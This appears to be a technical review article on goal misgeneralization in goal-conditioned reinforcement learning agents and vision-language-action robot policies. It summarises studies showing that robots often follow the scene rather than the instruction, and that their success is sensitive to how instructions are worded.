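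The quasimetric network did not help on robot-arm tasks. QRL's success rate was close to zero with either network, and GCIVL tended to do worse with the quasimetric network than with the ordinary one. The quasimetric assumption suits travel through a maze but evidently not everything a robot does. The paper's own design drops the quasimetric requirement and sets V(s, g) = −‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖, the negative of the distance between a learned code for the state and a separately learned code for the goal. Together with a smoother training objective and a planner that sets intermediate goals, this design had the best results on 20 of 22 datasets.

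An agent that climbed the leaky value map would head for the wall nearest the goal and stay there, and it might be very good at getting there. Its effective goal would be to minimize straight-line distance instead of travel time. This would resemble CoinRun, where the agent pursued the right-hand wall instead of the coin. The leak makes it plausible that the agents pursued a wrong goal, but value maps and success rates don't demonstrate this because they don't show where the agents ended up. The policy is a separate part of the system and may not follow the map, and an agent whose values are wrong in many places could also just move around indecisively.

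### Where agents go when they miss

Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, traces where the agents went. The agents live on a small grid, mostly 8 × 8 cells, and can move up, down, left or right. They earn a reward only for reaching the goal. After training, an agent always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest learned value. So for any given goal, each cell leads to exactly one next cell, and drawing an arrow from each cell to the next produces a functional graph.

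Following the arrows shows where the agent ends up from each starting cell. Because the grid is finite, every path eventually reaches the goal, stops at another cell or enters a loop. Dash calls these outcomes attractors, and the cells that lead to an attractor are its basin. She trained 100 agents, 20 in each of five settings that varied the size of the grid, the walls, the learning rule and the choice of practice goals. This produced 7,760 graphs, one for each combination of agent and goal.

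| Pattern | Share of graphs | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| At least three-quarters of cells lead to the goal | 17.4% | 94.4% |
| One wrong endpoint captures at least half the cells, and more than the goal does | 54.1% | 7.3% |
| Paths split among several endpoints | 24.5% | 24.4% |
| Everything else | 4.0% | 55.4% |

Agents converged on a single wrong place more often than they scattered aimlessly. In the second group, an average of 73% of starting cells led to the most common wrong endpoint. A success rate also doesn't show how sharply behaviour can change between neighbouring goals. One agent reached the goal at (3, 4) from every start, but when the goal was the diagonally adjacent cell (4, 3), it ended at the same wrong place from most starts.

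This looks a lot like an agent pursuing the wrong goal, but it is hard to be confident that these agents could have achieved the intended one, as Shah and colleagues' test for goal misgeneralization requires. The agents had trained for only 500 episodes. In the main setting they succeeded 44% of the time on average, and runs with identical set-ups ranged from 26% to 67%.

The rules of the grid also make the endpoints ambiguous. An agent cannot choose to stand still, so it stops at a wrong cell only if it keeps pushing against a wall or the edge. If the learned value has a false peak in the middle of the grid, the agent will usually step off it and back again, which appears in the graph as a loop. A loop could therefore mean that the agent has reached such a peak or that the learned values are incoherent.

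Comparing where the agent ends up under more goals would help identify the failure. If it ends up in the same place when told to reach (4, 3) as when told to reach some other cell, it may be confusing the two goals. If it ends up in the same corner whatever the goal, it is more like the agent that always went north.

The study is better evidence of what misses look like than of how agents handle unfamiliar goals. Dash drew the training goals from the same grid she tested on, and the network received each goal's coordinates directly, with no separate encoder. If agents converge on wrong endpoints even for familiar goals, they presumably do so for unfamiliar ones too, but testing this would require holding some goals out of training.

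Dash also offers a quick way to find the goals that the agent will fail to reach. The check counts, for each goal, the neighbouring cells from which the agent steps into it. If the count is zero, the agent cannot reach the goal from any start except the goal itself. In the main setting, Dash flagged every goal that at most half its neighbours led into. Of the flagged goals, 92% had success rates below 25%, and the rule caught 93% of all such goals. The check is less reliable at predicting which goals the agent will reach, because all the neighbours can lead into a goal while most of the grid leads somewhere else. It finds both kinds of miss but cannot distinguish between them.

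### Does a better goal encoding improve control?

Sakib and colleagues found that an exact goal encoding did no better than a learned one in a large maze, which casts doubt on the idea that bad encodings caused most of the misses. The learned encoding might have been good enough, though, so the researchers also made the exact one worse on purpose.

Their encoding listed the shortest distances to the goal from 256 landmarks. They first distorted only the largest distances. At the strongest setting, the encoding still ranked nearby goals almost perfectly but tended to rank distant goals in reverse order, with a rank correlation of −0.41. Success rates fell by about six percentage points with GCIVL and five with a second algorithm, but the researchers could not distinguish either drop from chance. They then replaced the distances by giving each cell of the maze its own fixed list of random numbers.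 With GCIVL, agents using these random codes succeeded 31.9% of the time, about as often as with the exact or the learned encoding.

A random code identifies the cell the agent should reach but contains no information about where the cell is. The agents seem to have used every encoding this way, as a label for the cell. The encoding still made some difference, since agents that received the goal's plain coordinates scored only 15.7%. But plain coordinates gave 71.0% once the agents also had the richer description of their own position that had raised the learned encoding to 84%. So the learned goal encoding added 13 points, and the richer description of position added over 50.

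In most of the misses in this maze, then, the agent probably read the goal correctly but failed to reach it. The richer description did not help in robot-arm tasks, and the researchers didn't test agents that see images, so this result may hold only in mazes.

The result may also hold only for familiar goals. The random codes of neighbouring cells have nothing in common, so an agent can act on a code only if it has practised with it. The benchmark's test goals were held out of training, but each code covers a whole cell of the maze, and the agents had presumably practised reaching other points in the same cells. If a goal had been in a cell that contained no training goals, its random code would have been useless to the agent, but its distances could still have indicated where it was. A good encoding should help most with goals of this kind, which the experiment did not test.

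Another line of work suggests that these encoders fail because they encode the goal separately from the state. In the designs above, φ(g) stays the same wherever the agent is. If the goal is a photograph with the drawer open and a cube on the shelf, the encoding is identical before and after the robot opens the drawer, so the policy has to work out what remains to be done. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a distance-based encoding like that of Park and colleagues and adjusts it to the current state. The adjusted encoding, φ(g | s), can emphasize whatever still differs between the state and the goal. Separate encoding may help explain why the distance-based encoding failed completely on the image puzzles, where the raw-image agents compared the state and goal images from the start.

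Lei and colleagues' method improved the success rate on all but one of the maze tasks with exact positions. On robot-arm tasks and puzzles, it matched the original encoding in some cases and did worse in others. When they removed the part that highlights differences between state and goal, which gives the method its name, success in the mazes dropped by less than four points. Most of the gain came from a set of learned gates that control how much the state can alter the encoding.

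The gates also had a flaw. When they were closed, the module was supposed to return the original encoding unchanged, but the version the researchers ran shrank it to 1.8% of its original magnitude. A rearranged version that did return the encoding unchanged recovered 8 of the 25 points lost on tasks where the method had hurt performance.

An encoding that depends on the state could also introduce a new way to misread a goal. Adjusting the goal to the state helps if the adjustment reflects what remains to be done. But if particular scenes went with particular goals in training, the system could learn to adjust the goal towards whatever usually happened in the current scene. The agent that read "red" as the north room relied on a regularity like this, and a robot with a camera has many more to rely on.

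## Do robot policies follow the instruction or the scene?

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs motor commands. Developers usually start with a vision-language model, which has already been trained on images and text, and train it further to reproduce the movements in demonstrations where someone steers a robot through a task. Each demonstration has an instruction attached, such as "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket". The instruction specifies the goal, and the model has to learn which arm movements it calls for.

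Several of these models succeed more than 95% of the time on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO tests policies on the same tasks they were trained on, with the objects moved so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Most training scenes also have only one task. A policy could therefore score well by recognising the scene and repeating the movement it learned for it, whatever the instruction.

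### When the scene gives the task away

Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, explain this shortcut with Bayes' rule. If v is the image, ℓ the instruction and a the action, then

π(a | v, ℓ) = p(a | v) × p(ℓ | a, v) / p(ℓ | v).

The first factor is how likely the action is in this scene before any instruction. The fraction adjusts that probability for the instruction. Suppose that in training, every scene with a bottle on the table came with the instruction "pick up the bottle". The image then determines the instruction, so the numerator and denominator both equal 1 and the policy reduces to p(a | v).

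The same point can be written as an inequality, I(ℓ; a | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v). In the training data, the information that the action a carries about the instruction ℓ, given the image v, can't exceed the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. Ten equally common tasks in one scene leave about 3.3 bits of uncertainty, and a single task leaves none. When each scene has only one task, a policy can ignore the instruction without increasing its training loss, though this doesn't prove that it will.

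To see how far the images alone could take a policy, Lian and colleagues trained one without any instructions. On 24 simulated tasks from a benchmark called RoboCasa, it succeeded 44.6% of the time, compared with 47.8% for the same model trained with instructions. They then repeated the comparison on LIBERO's four groups of tasks:

| LIBERO group | Trained with instructions | Trained without instructions |
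|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

The Goal group is different because its ten tasks share one scene. The policy succeeded there about one time in ten, as expected if it can't identify which task the user wants.

These experiments show what a policy can do without instructions, but an ordinary policy may behave differently when it has them. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) took three policies trained in the normal way and removed the instruction only at test time. With instructions, all three had succeeded on at least 94% of LIBERO trials. Without them, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded on 69.1%, π0.5 on 51.7% and its predecessor π0 on 18.5%. A missing instruction is also an unfamiliar input, which may explain some of the drop. Even so, policies that do equally well on the standard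 test evidently differ a lot in how much they rely on the scene.

### Asking for a different object

A more direct check is the target-swap test, which names a different valid target in the same scene and records whether the behaviour changes to match. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, ran this test in ten scenes from LIBERO's Object group. Each scene contains six objects, one of which is the usual target. The researchers changed only one noun in the instruction, for example from "ketchup" to "milk", and kept the objects and the robot's starting position the same. Every object they asked for was visible, within reach and present in the training data.

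The researchers tested two vision-language-action models, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.7 from NVIDIA. They also tested two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. They then repeated the test with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on a real robot in six scenes. For each trial, they recorded which object the robot made a committed attempt to reach and whether it completed the task with that object.

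| Policy | Tried for requested object | Completed requested task | Tried for old target | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, simulation | 13.0% | 11.5% | 86.5% | 69.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulation | 1.3% | 0.5% | 96.5% | 90.9% |
| FastWAM, simulation | 0.5% | 0.0% | 98.3% | 95.0% |
| LingBot-VA, simulation | 1.8% | 1.3% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| π0.5, real robot | 10.8% | 5.8% | 80.8% | 74.2% |
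| GR00T N1.7, real robot | 4.2% | 3.3% | 94.2% | 90.8% |

A robot choosing among the six objects at random would have chosen the requested one about 17% of the time. All four policies did worse, though they had completed at least 98% of the simulated tasks with the original instructions.

Fang and colleagues found the same tendency with their own benchmark, LIBERO-CF, which puts 50 new tasks into LIBERO scenes. They counted how often the gripper touched the requested object and how often it touched the object from the original task (it sometimes touched both). OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 4.7% of trials and the original one in 83.6%. For π0.5, the figures were 30.8% and 65.6%.

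The averages hide large differences between kinds of swap. When the new target was an object that had appeared only in the background during training, π0 touched it 70.9% of the time. In the group of tasks most like Jiang and colleagues' test, the rate was 6.0%.

Instructions that change the destination may be even harder to follow. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) adds 59 new tasks to familiar LIBERO scenes. The success rate of π0.5 fell from 93.8% on the original tasks to 21.4% on the new ones. It succeeded in 29.3% of trials when the new instruction named a different object to pick up. When the instruction named a different place to put the object, such as the stove instead of the plate, it failed in all 260 trials. As with the button puzzles, the success rate doesn't show what the robot did instead.

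### Where the requested goal gets lost

The policies don't seem to ignore the words altogether. When Jiang and colleagues replaced whole instructions with random sentences in the Object scenes, success at the original task fell from at least 98% to between 49% and 87%, depending on the policy. In a demonstration on a single task, however, Zhou and colleagues replaced an instruction about a bottle of salad dressing with strings like "fdsgfdsgsd", and the robot made almost the same movement towards the bottle.

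When the instruction named a new target, π0.5 still tried for the old one in 86.5% of trials but completed the old task in only 69.5%, far less often than with the original instruction. The new noun seems to have disturbed the robot's movement without redirecting it.

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the network's internal activations encoded the new target. They averaged the activations at the positions of the instruction's words and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the requested object from that average. The probes were right almost every time for both π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, on data from both the simulated and the real scenes. So the network still encoded the request for milk while the arm reached for the ketchup.

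This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the probes used the same positions where the word "milk" enters the network. Their success shows little more than that the network had kept the word. It doesn't show that the network had connected the word with the carton on the table. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that probe accuracy can't establish that a policy uses the information.

The researchers also analyzed attention, the mechanism by which these networks combine information from different parts of the input, to estimate how much each part contributed to the actions. For π0.5, the instruction's share was 26–28% on LIBERO, about 10% on the real robot, and only about 2% in RoboTwin 2.0, a simulation of two-armed robots. For GR00T N1.7, it ranged from 12% to 23%.

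A small share is not necessarily a fault, because one word can settle which object to pick up, while the robot needs the images throughout the movement. A single example from π0.5 is more suggestive of a fault. When the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce, the attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce, and the robot picked that up.

Intervening on the policy gives better evidence about cause than inspecting it. Fang and colleagues' method, counterfactual action guidance, computes an action with the instruction and another without it, then exaggerates the difference:

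a = a_without + ω (a_with − a_without).

If the arm would move 10 cm to the left without the instruction and 8 cm with it, setting ω to 1.5 makes it move 10 + 1.5 × (8 − 10) = 7 cm. Amplifying the instruction's effect this way should help if the effect is in the right direction but too weak. The method raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 30.8% to 40.5% without retraining. The rate reached 46.3% when a separate policy, trained only on images, supplied the no-instruction action.

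Some of that gain could be luck, because an arm pushed away from the old target may bump into the right one. Still, the gain suggests that in π0.5 the requested goal often reaches the part of the network that produces movements, but the scene has more influence there. OpenVLA-OFT shows much less sign of this, improving from 4.7% to 5.8% with the first version and 11.3% with the second. Raising ω too far also makes the robot clumsy.

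The failure therefore occurs after the words have entered the network and before the arm moves. The goal encoder works if we define its job as only representing the words, but the tomato sauce example suggests that it can fail if its job includes finding the named object in the image. Either way, a correct internal record of the goal does not guarantee that the policy will act on it, so inspecting the network may not reveal a misread goal.

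The final round of training appears to tie the instruction to the scene. Jiang and colleagues compared π0.5 before and after developers adapted it to LIBERO. Beforehand, instructions that named the same object had similar representations even when they came from different scenes. Afterwards, the middle layers grouped instructions mainly by scene. The researchers do not claim that this change caused the failures, but one would expect it from data with one task per scene.

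### A wrong goal or a memorised movement?

These failures have most of the features of goal misgeneralization. The demonstrations were correct, the new instructions were clear, and the robots usually completed the wrong task competently. Shah and colleagues' test also requires that the system could have achieved the intended goal. When Fang and colleagues removed the original target from the scene and kept the new instruction, success rose from 24.4% to 54.4% for π0.5, and from 20% to 40% on average across three policies. This is some evidence that the policies met the requirement, and π0.5 could probably have carried out the instruction in many of the trials where it went for the old target.

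But the robots may not have been pursuing the old target either. When Zhou and colleagues took the salad dressing away, the robot still reached for where the dressing normally stood and grasped at the air. When they put a can of alphabet soup there instead, the robot picked up the soup, although the instruction still specified salad dressing. Moving the target more than 0.2 units in the simulator reduced the success of π0 and an earlier version of OpenVLA to zero, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units.

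A robot whose effective goal was to pick up the salad dressing would follow the bottle to its new position. This robot seems to have memorised a movement, which makes it closer to what Langosco and colleagues call a device than to an agent with the wrong goal. Jiang and colleagues' swaps can't separate the two explanations because the old target stayed in its usual place. A robot trying to get the ketchup and one repeating the ketchup movement would have done the same thing.

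Fang and colleagues' real-robot tests come closer to separating pursuit of the wrong object from repetition of a fixed movement, because the researchers moved the objects randomly between trials. They had adapted π0.5 to scenes with one well-practised task each. In one scene, the practised task involved a cup, and the robot had received no demonstrations for the cube or the basketball next to it. It succeeded in five of its ten attempts at the cube, and in four of the five failures it fell back on the practised behaviour. A robot repeating one fixed movement could not keep finding a cup that moved around, so these failures look more like pursuit of the wrong object. But four trials are not many, and nobody seems to have run a large test that both swaps the instruction and moves the old target.

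Zhou and colleagues call what they saw severe overfitting, meaning that the policies fit their training examples too closely to cope with anything else. This is compatible with goal misgeneralization, because overfitting explains how a policy learned the wrong mapping, while goal misgeneralization describes what some of those mappings do. For the relocation objection, it matters more whether larger and more varied data would remove the problem.

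Lian and colleagues tested whether policies still learn the shortcut of relying on the scene instead of the instruction when the training data is diverse. They used BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two collections of real-robot demonstrations recorded in varied settings. A policy trained without instructions had an error of 0.13 in predicting the demonstrated movements, compared with 0.08 for a policy with instructions. They consider these errors comparable and conclude that the shortcut exists even in diverse data.

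Those numbers can also be read more hopefully. The instruction reduced the error by more than a third, so training on this data does encourage a policy to use it. The low error without instructions may also be weak evidence of a shortcut, because once an arm is halfway to a spoon, the image is enough to predict its next movement.

### What gets a robot to switch targets?

These policies can learn to depend on the instruction, as they did in LIBERO's Goal scene. All four policies in Jiang and colleagues' study completed its tasks at least 97% of the time, but no more than 12% of the time when random sentences replaced the instructions. The ten tasks share a scene, so the policies could not have learned to succeed at them without using the instructions.

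The policies may learn something quite narrow there. When Hou and Zhao gave π0.5 nine new tasks in the Goal scenes, its success rate fell from 97% to 30%. It had apparently learned something closer to a list of ten instructions than a general way to combine objects, places and actions.

Hou and Zhao also added demonstrations of new tasks in familiar scenes. Training on 56 demonstrations of one new task raised π0.5's success rate on it from 3.75% to 90%. With five new tasks, the success rate reached only 28%, and adding the 40 original tasks to the training data lowered it to 4%. When trained on 16 new tasks without the original tasks, the model succeeded at them 6.2% of the time. Hou and Zhao conclude that current models have fundamental difficulty with diverse instructions.

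That conclusion seems too strong. A policy that fails 94% of the time on tasks it has practised may just need more or better training, and Hou and Zhao used a lightweight method on a single graphics card. The same model performed well on the ten original tasks in the Goal scene.

Fang and colleagues got more encouraging results from very little data. In their real-robot scenes, they used 20 demonstrations of the usual task and varied the number for each alternative. Across four alternative tasks with ten trials each, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with no demonstrations of the alternatives, 8 with one demonstration of each and 22 with two. Adding their guidance method raised these totals to 8, 20 and 30. As with the keys in the house, a few examples that break the link between scene and task can make a large difference, though many trials here still failed.

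Lian and colleagues' remedy, LangForce, changes the training objective so that developers can keep using the data they have. It adds 64 learned tokens to the network's input and passes only their activations to the part that generates movements. Each token can use only what comes before it in the input. If the tokens come between the image and the instruction, they can therefore reflect only the image, and if they come last, they can reflect both. Training predicts the demonstrated movement from both arrangements and also tries to increase

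log p(ℓ | a, v) − log p(ℓ | v).

This quantity is high when the instruction is easier to guess from the image and the action together than from the image alone. A movement that the robot would make under any instruction does not increase it. After training, the robot uses only the arrangement that puts the tokens last.

The implementation doesn't quite match this explanation. It represents the action a with the tokens that come before the instruction, and those tokens can't carry any information about the instruction beyond what is already in the image. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the method helps than that this explanation is correct.

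LangForce still raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks unlike the training data. The tokens without the new objective accounted for only 2.3 points of that gain. On RoboCasa, average success rose from 47.8% to 52.6%. The researchers also trained a real robot with 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene. LangForce picked and placed the vegetables successfully in 97 of 120 trials, against 71 for the ordinary version. None of these tests paired a scene that training had tied to one target with an instruction naming another, so it is hard to say how LangForce would do on Jiang and colleagues' swaps. Lian and colleagues regard better data as the long-term solution and recommend collecting demonstrations in scenes where several tasks are possible.

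Every scene in the *InstructMove* benchmark (2026) is built to have at least two plausible goals, only one of which matches the instruction. The scoring separates reaching for the wrong object from mishandling the right one. *GE-Act 2.0* (2026) reports a similar test of a world-action model on real robots, with instructions that picked out a target by its identity, colour, size, shape, position or order. Over 295 trials, the robots reached the correct target 83.1% of the time and completed the task 72.9% of the time, so some failures came after they had found the right object. The test used familiar actions, and choosing among several possible targets is easier than ignoring one that training has always rewarded. But a robot that followed only the scene could not have reached the correct target anywhere near 83% of the time.

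## How much does the wording of an instruction change what a robot does?

A paraphrase changes the words of an instruction but keeps the goal. "Turn on the stove" and "switch on the stove" call for the same movement in the same scene. If a robot reliably succeeds with one wording and fails with the other, it has the skill, so the failure must come from how it turns the words into behaviour. Failure after a target swap is harder to interpret because the swap also changes the goal, and the robot may just be worse at the new task.

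This comparison is fair only if the two wordings mean the same thing. Researchers usually have a language model write the paraphrases, and some of these change the meaning. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used 240 paraphrases that a second language model had approved as equivalent. One of the researchers checked them by hand and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task. Leaving those out moved the measured effects by less than their margin of error, though the check relied on one person's judgement.

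### Changing one word

In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) looked for tiny changes in wording that make a large difference to a robot's success. They tested π0.5 adapted to LIBERO and π0 adapted to BridgeDataV2, both in simulation. The training of this version of π0 had already included rewordings of each task, meant to make the model less sensitive to language.

For each task, the researchers generated many wordings and had a language model propose sets whose wordings differed by a single edit. They ran each wording 50 times on π0.5 and usually 72 times on π0, then kept the sets with a statistically significant gap between the best and worst wording.

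| Edit | Policy | Change in success (points) |
|---|---|---|
| "switch on the stove" → "switch on the hot plate" | π0.5 | −98 |
| "turn on the stove" → "fire up the stove" | π0.5 | +94 |
| "plate" → "dish" | π0.5 | −56 |
| "plate" → "dish" | π0 | −19 |
| adding "purple" to "eggplant" | π0 | +61 on one task, −30 on another |
| adding "black" to "keyboard" | π0 | +42 |
| adding "yellow" to "plate" | π0 | −22 |
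| adding "black" to "bowl" | π0.5 | −20 |

The robot succeeded every time with "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time with "switch on the hot plate". Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised the success rate by 44 points.

Specific everyday names usually worked better than general ones such as "dish", "can" or "drink". For π0, adding a colour tended to help when the object's name had not occurred in training and to hurt when it had. Perhaps "black" helps the policy locate the keyboard when the word "keyboard" has little effect on it, while "yellow plate" is just less familiar than "plate". But "purple" helped on one eggplant task and hurt on another, so no simple rule about colours covers every case.

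These are the most striking examples from a large search, so they show how big the effect can get, not its typical size. Watts and Cui tested 426 pairs of wordings for π0.5 without correcting for the number of comparisons, and they note that chance alone would produce about 21 significant results. Some of the smaller differences may therefore be due to chance, but a fall from 100% to 2% over 50 runs is not.

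The swings were also concentrated in tasks that π0.5 had been finetuned on, where 44% of the pairs showed a significant swing of at least 18 points. On other tasks, only 5% of pairs did, which is roughly what chance would produce.

Watts and Cui also removed eight of the 23 significant sets for π0.5 because a vague word might have referred to more than one object. A robot that picks the wrong "bottle" from a table with two bottles has received an unclear instruction. However, they kept sets in which the vague wording did better.

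### How much can the best wording achieve?

Watts and Cui then searched for the best wording of each task. In each of three rounds, a vision-language model wrote 16 rewordings and the researchers tested them in simulation. After the first round, the model used all the earlier scores to write the next batch. They compared the results on 12 tasks. Five used only nouns that had appeared in π0's training, and the other seven each included at least one new noun.

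Before the search, π0 did 21 points better on the familiar tasks than on the unfamiliar ones. With the best wording for every task, the gap shrank to 3 points. The best phrases did equally well on object layouts that the researchers had not used to choose them, so the phrases had not succeeded just by luck.

They conclude that much of the apparent failure to generalize to new tasks was a failure to handle the wording of the instruction. This matters for the relocation objection because people can easily mistake a low success rate on a new task for a missing skill. Here the robot could often make the right movement, but the usual instruction didn't trigger it.

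A phrase can work, though, even if the policy hasn't understood the goal. The search keeps any phrase that works, including one that triggers the right movement for some odd reason. Such a phrase would still show that the robot has the skill, but the robot might do something else if the objects moved or the scene changed.

The researchers also tried what they call adversarial wordings, which were convoluted and overcomplicated but not specially selected to make the policy fail. They ran π0.5 on 28 LIBERO tasks:

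| Wording | Success on finetuned tasks | Success on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction | 97% | 52% |
| Convoluted | 47% | 48% |
| Best found | 99% | 66% |

Convoluted wording lowered success by 50 points on the finetuned tasks and had no measurable effect on the others. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy responds to language only where it has been trained to. That fits the target-swap results, but it can't be the full explanation, since the best wording did raise success on the unfamiliar tasks.

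### Rewriting instructions before the robot moves

If a policy responds badly to certain words, another program could replace them. Watts and Cui gave a language model 5,453 wordings with a score for each and had it write 10 to 20 rules for rewording instructions. One rule was to keep "plate" and never use "dish", and another was to replace "onto" with "on". A language model uses the rules to rewrite each new instruction once, before the robot starts moving. The policy stays the same.

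The scores varied in quality. For eight tasks, they came from simulated runs. The other tasks had no simulation, so the researchers measured how closely the policy's predicted gripper movements matched those in recorded demonstrations. This measure correlated moderately (0.54) with actual success where the two could be compared.

The researchers tested the rules on the 12 tasks from the phrase search, none of which had contributed to the rules. Language models wrote some of the test instructions, and others came from a survey in which people aged 11 to 85 watched a video of each task and wrote how they would ask for it. The best kind of rulebook improved π0's success by 16% to 27%, depending on the type of instruction and which language model did the rewriting.

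Those gains are relative. Without rewriting, π0 succeeded only 23% to 26% of the time, so rewriting added 4 to 7 percentage points, and the robot still failed about 70% of the time.

Some of the gain also came from rewriting in general. In a control, the same language models rewrote instructions with only one generic rule. Compared with this control, the learned rules improved success by 23% to 29% on convoluted instructions, but by only 6% to 11% on the survey responses and 5% to 7% on ordinary requests written by a language model. Ordinary people's requests are probably the best guide to how useful the method would be, and the learned rules made a fairly small difference on those.

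With π0.5, the rules raised success on finetuned tasks from 93.6% to 97.8% and had no effect on other tasks. A few repairs accounted for most of the gain. For example, changing "hot plate" or "burner" to "stove" raised success by 45 percentage points on the roughly nine of 200 test phrases that used those words.

This approach is limited because the same rule can affect tasks differently. Adding the colour "purple", for example, would help with one eggplant task and harm another. When the researchers required every rule to work across all tasks, the language model produced rules that changed little and didn't improve results. Asking for rules that helped on average worked better. So far, the researchers have tested the method on only two policies and never on a physical robot, where the effects of wording might be larger or smaller.

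### Two sets of paraphrases, two rankings

Two larger benchmarks measure this sensitivity across many policies. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changes seven aspects of the LIBERO tasks, including the camera angle, the lighting and the wording. Some rewordings add irrelevant details, and others replace names with descriptions. In one, the robot has to "propel the flat surface used for holding food" towards "the area designated for cooking heat adjustment", which means pushing a plate to the front of the stove. Changes in wording lowered ten policies' scores by between 14 and 50 points. The average drop was about 25 points, the second smallest among the seven kinds of change.

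For *LIBERO-Para*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,092 paraphrases of the ten instructions in LIBERO's Goal group, where the tasks share a scene, so a policy has to use the instruction. Seven policies lost between 23 and 52 points on the paraphrases.

Changing the name of the object lowered success rates the most. The version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the Goal tasks succeeded 90.0% of the time when the paraphrase kept the object's name and 41.7% when it used a synonym. Another version, trained on four times as many tasks, lost about as much overall. Training on more tasks doesn't necessarily help if each object still has only one name in the training data.

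Indirect requests also lowered average success, from about 83% when the wording of the action stayed the same to about 48% when the request became a question or a hint, such as "Is the stove heating up?" It seems harsh to count every failure on that instruction as a misreading, because a robot that took it as a question and left the stove alone would have read the words reasonably.

Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*, ran six newer policies on both benchmarks, three times each. Their results for the unmodified tasks and the two language tests were:

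| Policy | Standard LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus, wording only | LIBERO-Para |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.5% | 86.0% | 71.3% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 97.9% | 83.9% | 74.3% |
| FastWAM | 96.6% | 67.0% | 51.2% |
| UnifoLM-VLA-0 | 97.9% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.1% | 89.0% | 75.7% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.6% | 89.1% | 70.5% |

The researchers consider the last three rows provisional because they have not fully confirmed that their set-up matches the official one. All six policies are within two points of each other on standard LIBERO, but the best is 31 points ahead of the worst on LIBERO-Para.

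The two language tests also rank the policies differently. Cosmos Policy comes second on LIBERO-Plus and fifth on LIBERO-Para. Wang and colleagues calculate a rank correlation of 0.60, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They warn that any single score for language robustness would depend heavily on how the test changes the wording.

The warning is sensible, but a small change in scores could shift the exact correlation. Cosmos Policy and Xiaomi-Robotics-0 differ by only 0.05 points on LIBERO-Plus, and if they swapped places, the correlation would be 0.77. UnifoLM-VLA-0 did best and FastWAM did worst on both tests.

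The size of the drop depends on which paraphrases are used, even within the same group of tasks. Li and colleagues found that rewording lowered OpenVLA-OFT's score in the Goal group by 10.4 points, while Kim and colleagues found a drop of about 33 points. Li and colleagues told their language model to preserve references to objects, and synonyms for objects caused most of the drop in LIBERO-Para.

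### Robust because it isn't listening

A policy that ignores its instruction will perform equally well under any wording. A high score on a paraphrase test may therefore mean either that the policy interprets many wordings correctly or that it ignores them all.

Fei and colleagues suspected the second explanation when rewording the instructions lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success relatively little. When they removed the instructions, its success in LIBERO's Object group barely changed. When they asked for different objects, success fell almost to zero, and in nearly all the runs they examined, the robot went on performing the original task, much as in the larger target-swap studies. LIBERO-PRO's results with meaningless strings had raised the same suspicion.

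Because a blank instruction is itself an unfamiliar input, Li and colleagues instead gave the robot a normal instruction from another task in the same group while still scoring it on the original task. If it succeeded, it hadn't needed the correct instruction. From this they calculated the policy's language share:

language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction.

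OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 96% of the time in the Object group when the instruction named the wrong object, so its language share was 2%. A paraphrase that harms performance no more than a wrong instruction can therefore lower its success rate by only about two percentage points. In the Goal group, a wrong instruction reduced its success rate to zero, so the language share was 100%, and a paraphrase lowered the success rate by 10.4 points.

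Across twelve combinations of policy and task group, paraphrasing the instructions caused a clear loss only where the language share was high. The original OpenVLA had a language share of at least 97% in every group and lost between 15.6 and 38.0 points. It was the most sensitive to paraphrasing of the three policies, partly because it relied most on its instructions. The newer OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 showed a clear loss only in the Goal group.

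The newer policies do use the instruction, though. All of their success in the Goal group depended on it, yet rewording removed only 10% of that success for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5, compared with 48% for the original OpenVLA. So the newer policies seem to cope better with rewording, at least when the names of the objects stay the same.

A language share can overstate how much a policy needs its instruction, because a wrong instruction may mislead the policy. A high share also does not always mean that rewording will hurt performance. π0.5 had a share of 67% in the Object group, where paraphrases had no measurable effect.

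The same ambiguity affects Watts and Cui's finding that convoluted wording did no measurable harm on unfamiliar tasks. Taken alone, that result would make π0.5 look more robust to convoluted wording on unfamiliar tasks than on tasks it had practised.

Recent benchmark scores also don't show how much of a policy's success depended on reading the instruction. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 91.2% success on LIBERO-Plus's language changes, the highest among the policies it compares. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports 83.9% for a different policy but cautions that its comparison does not demonstrate an understanding of all language variations.

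A better test combines paraphrases with wrong instructions. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests the robot from the same starting position with the original instruction, a paraphrase and an instruction for another task. A policy that follows instructions correctly should complete the original task when given the original instruction or the paraphrase, but not when given the instruction for the other task.

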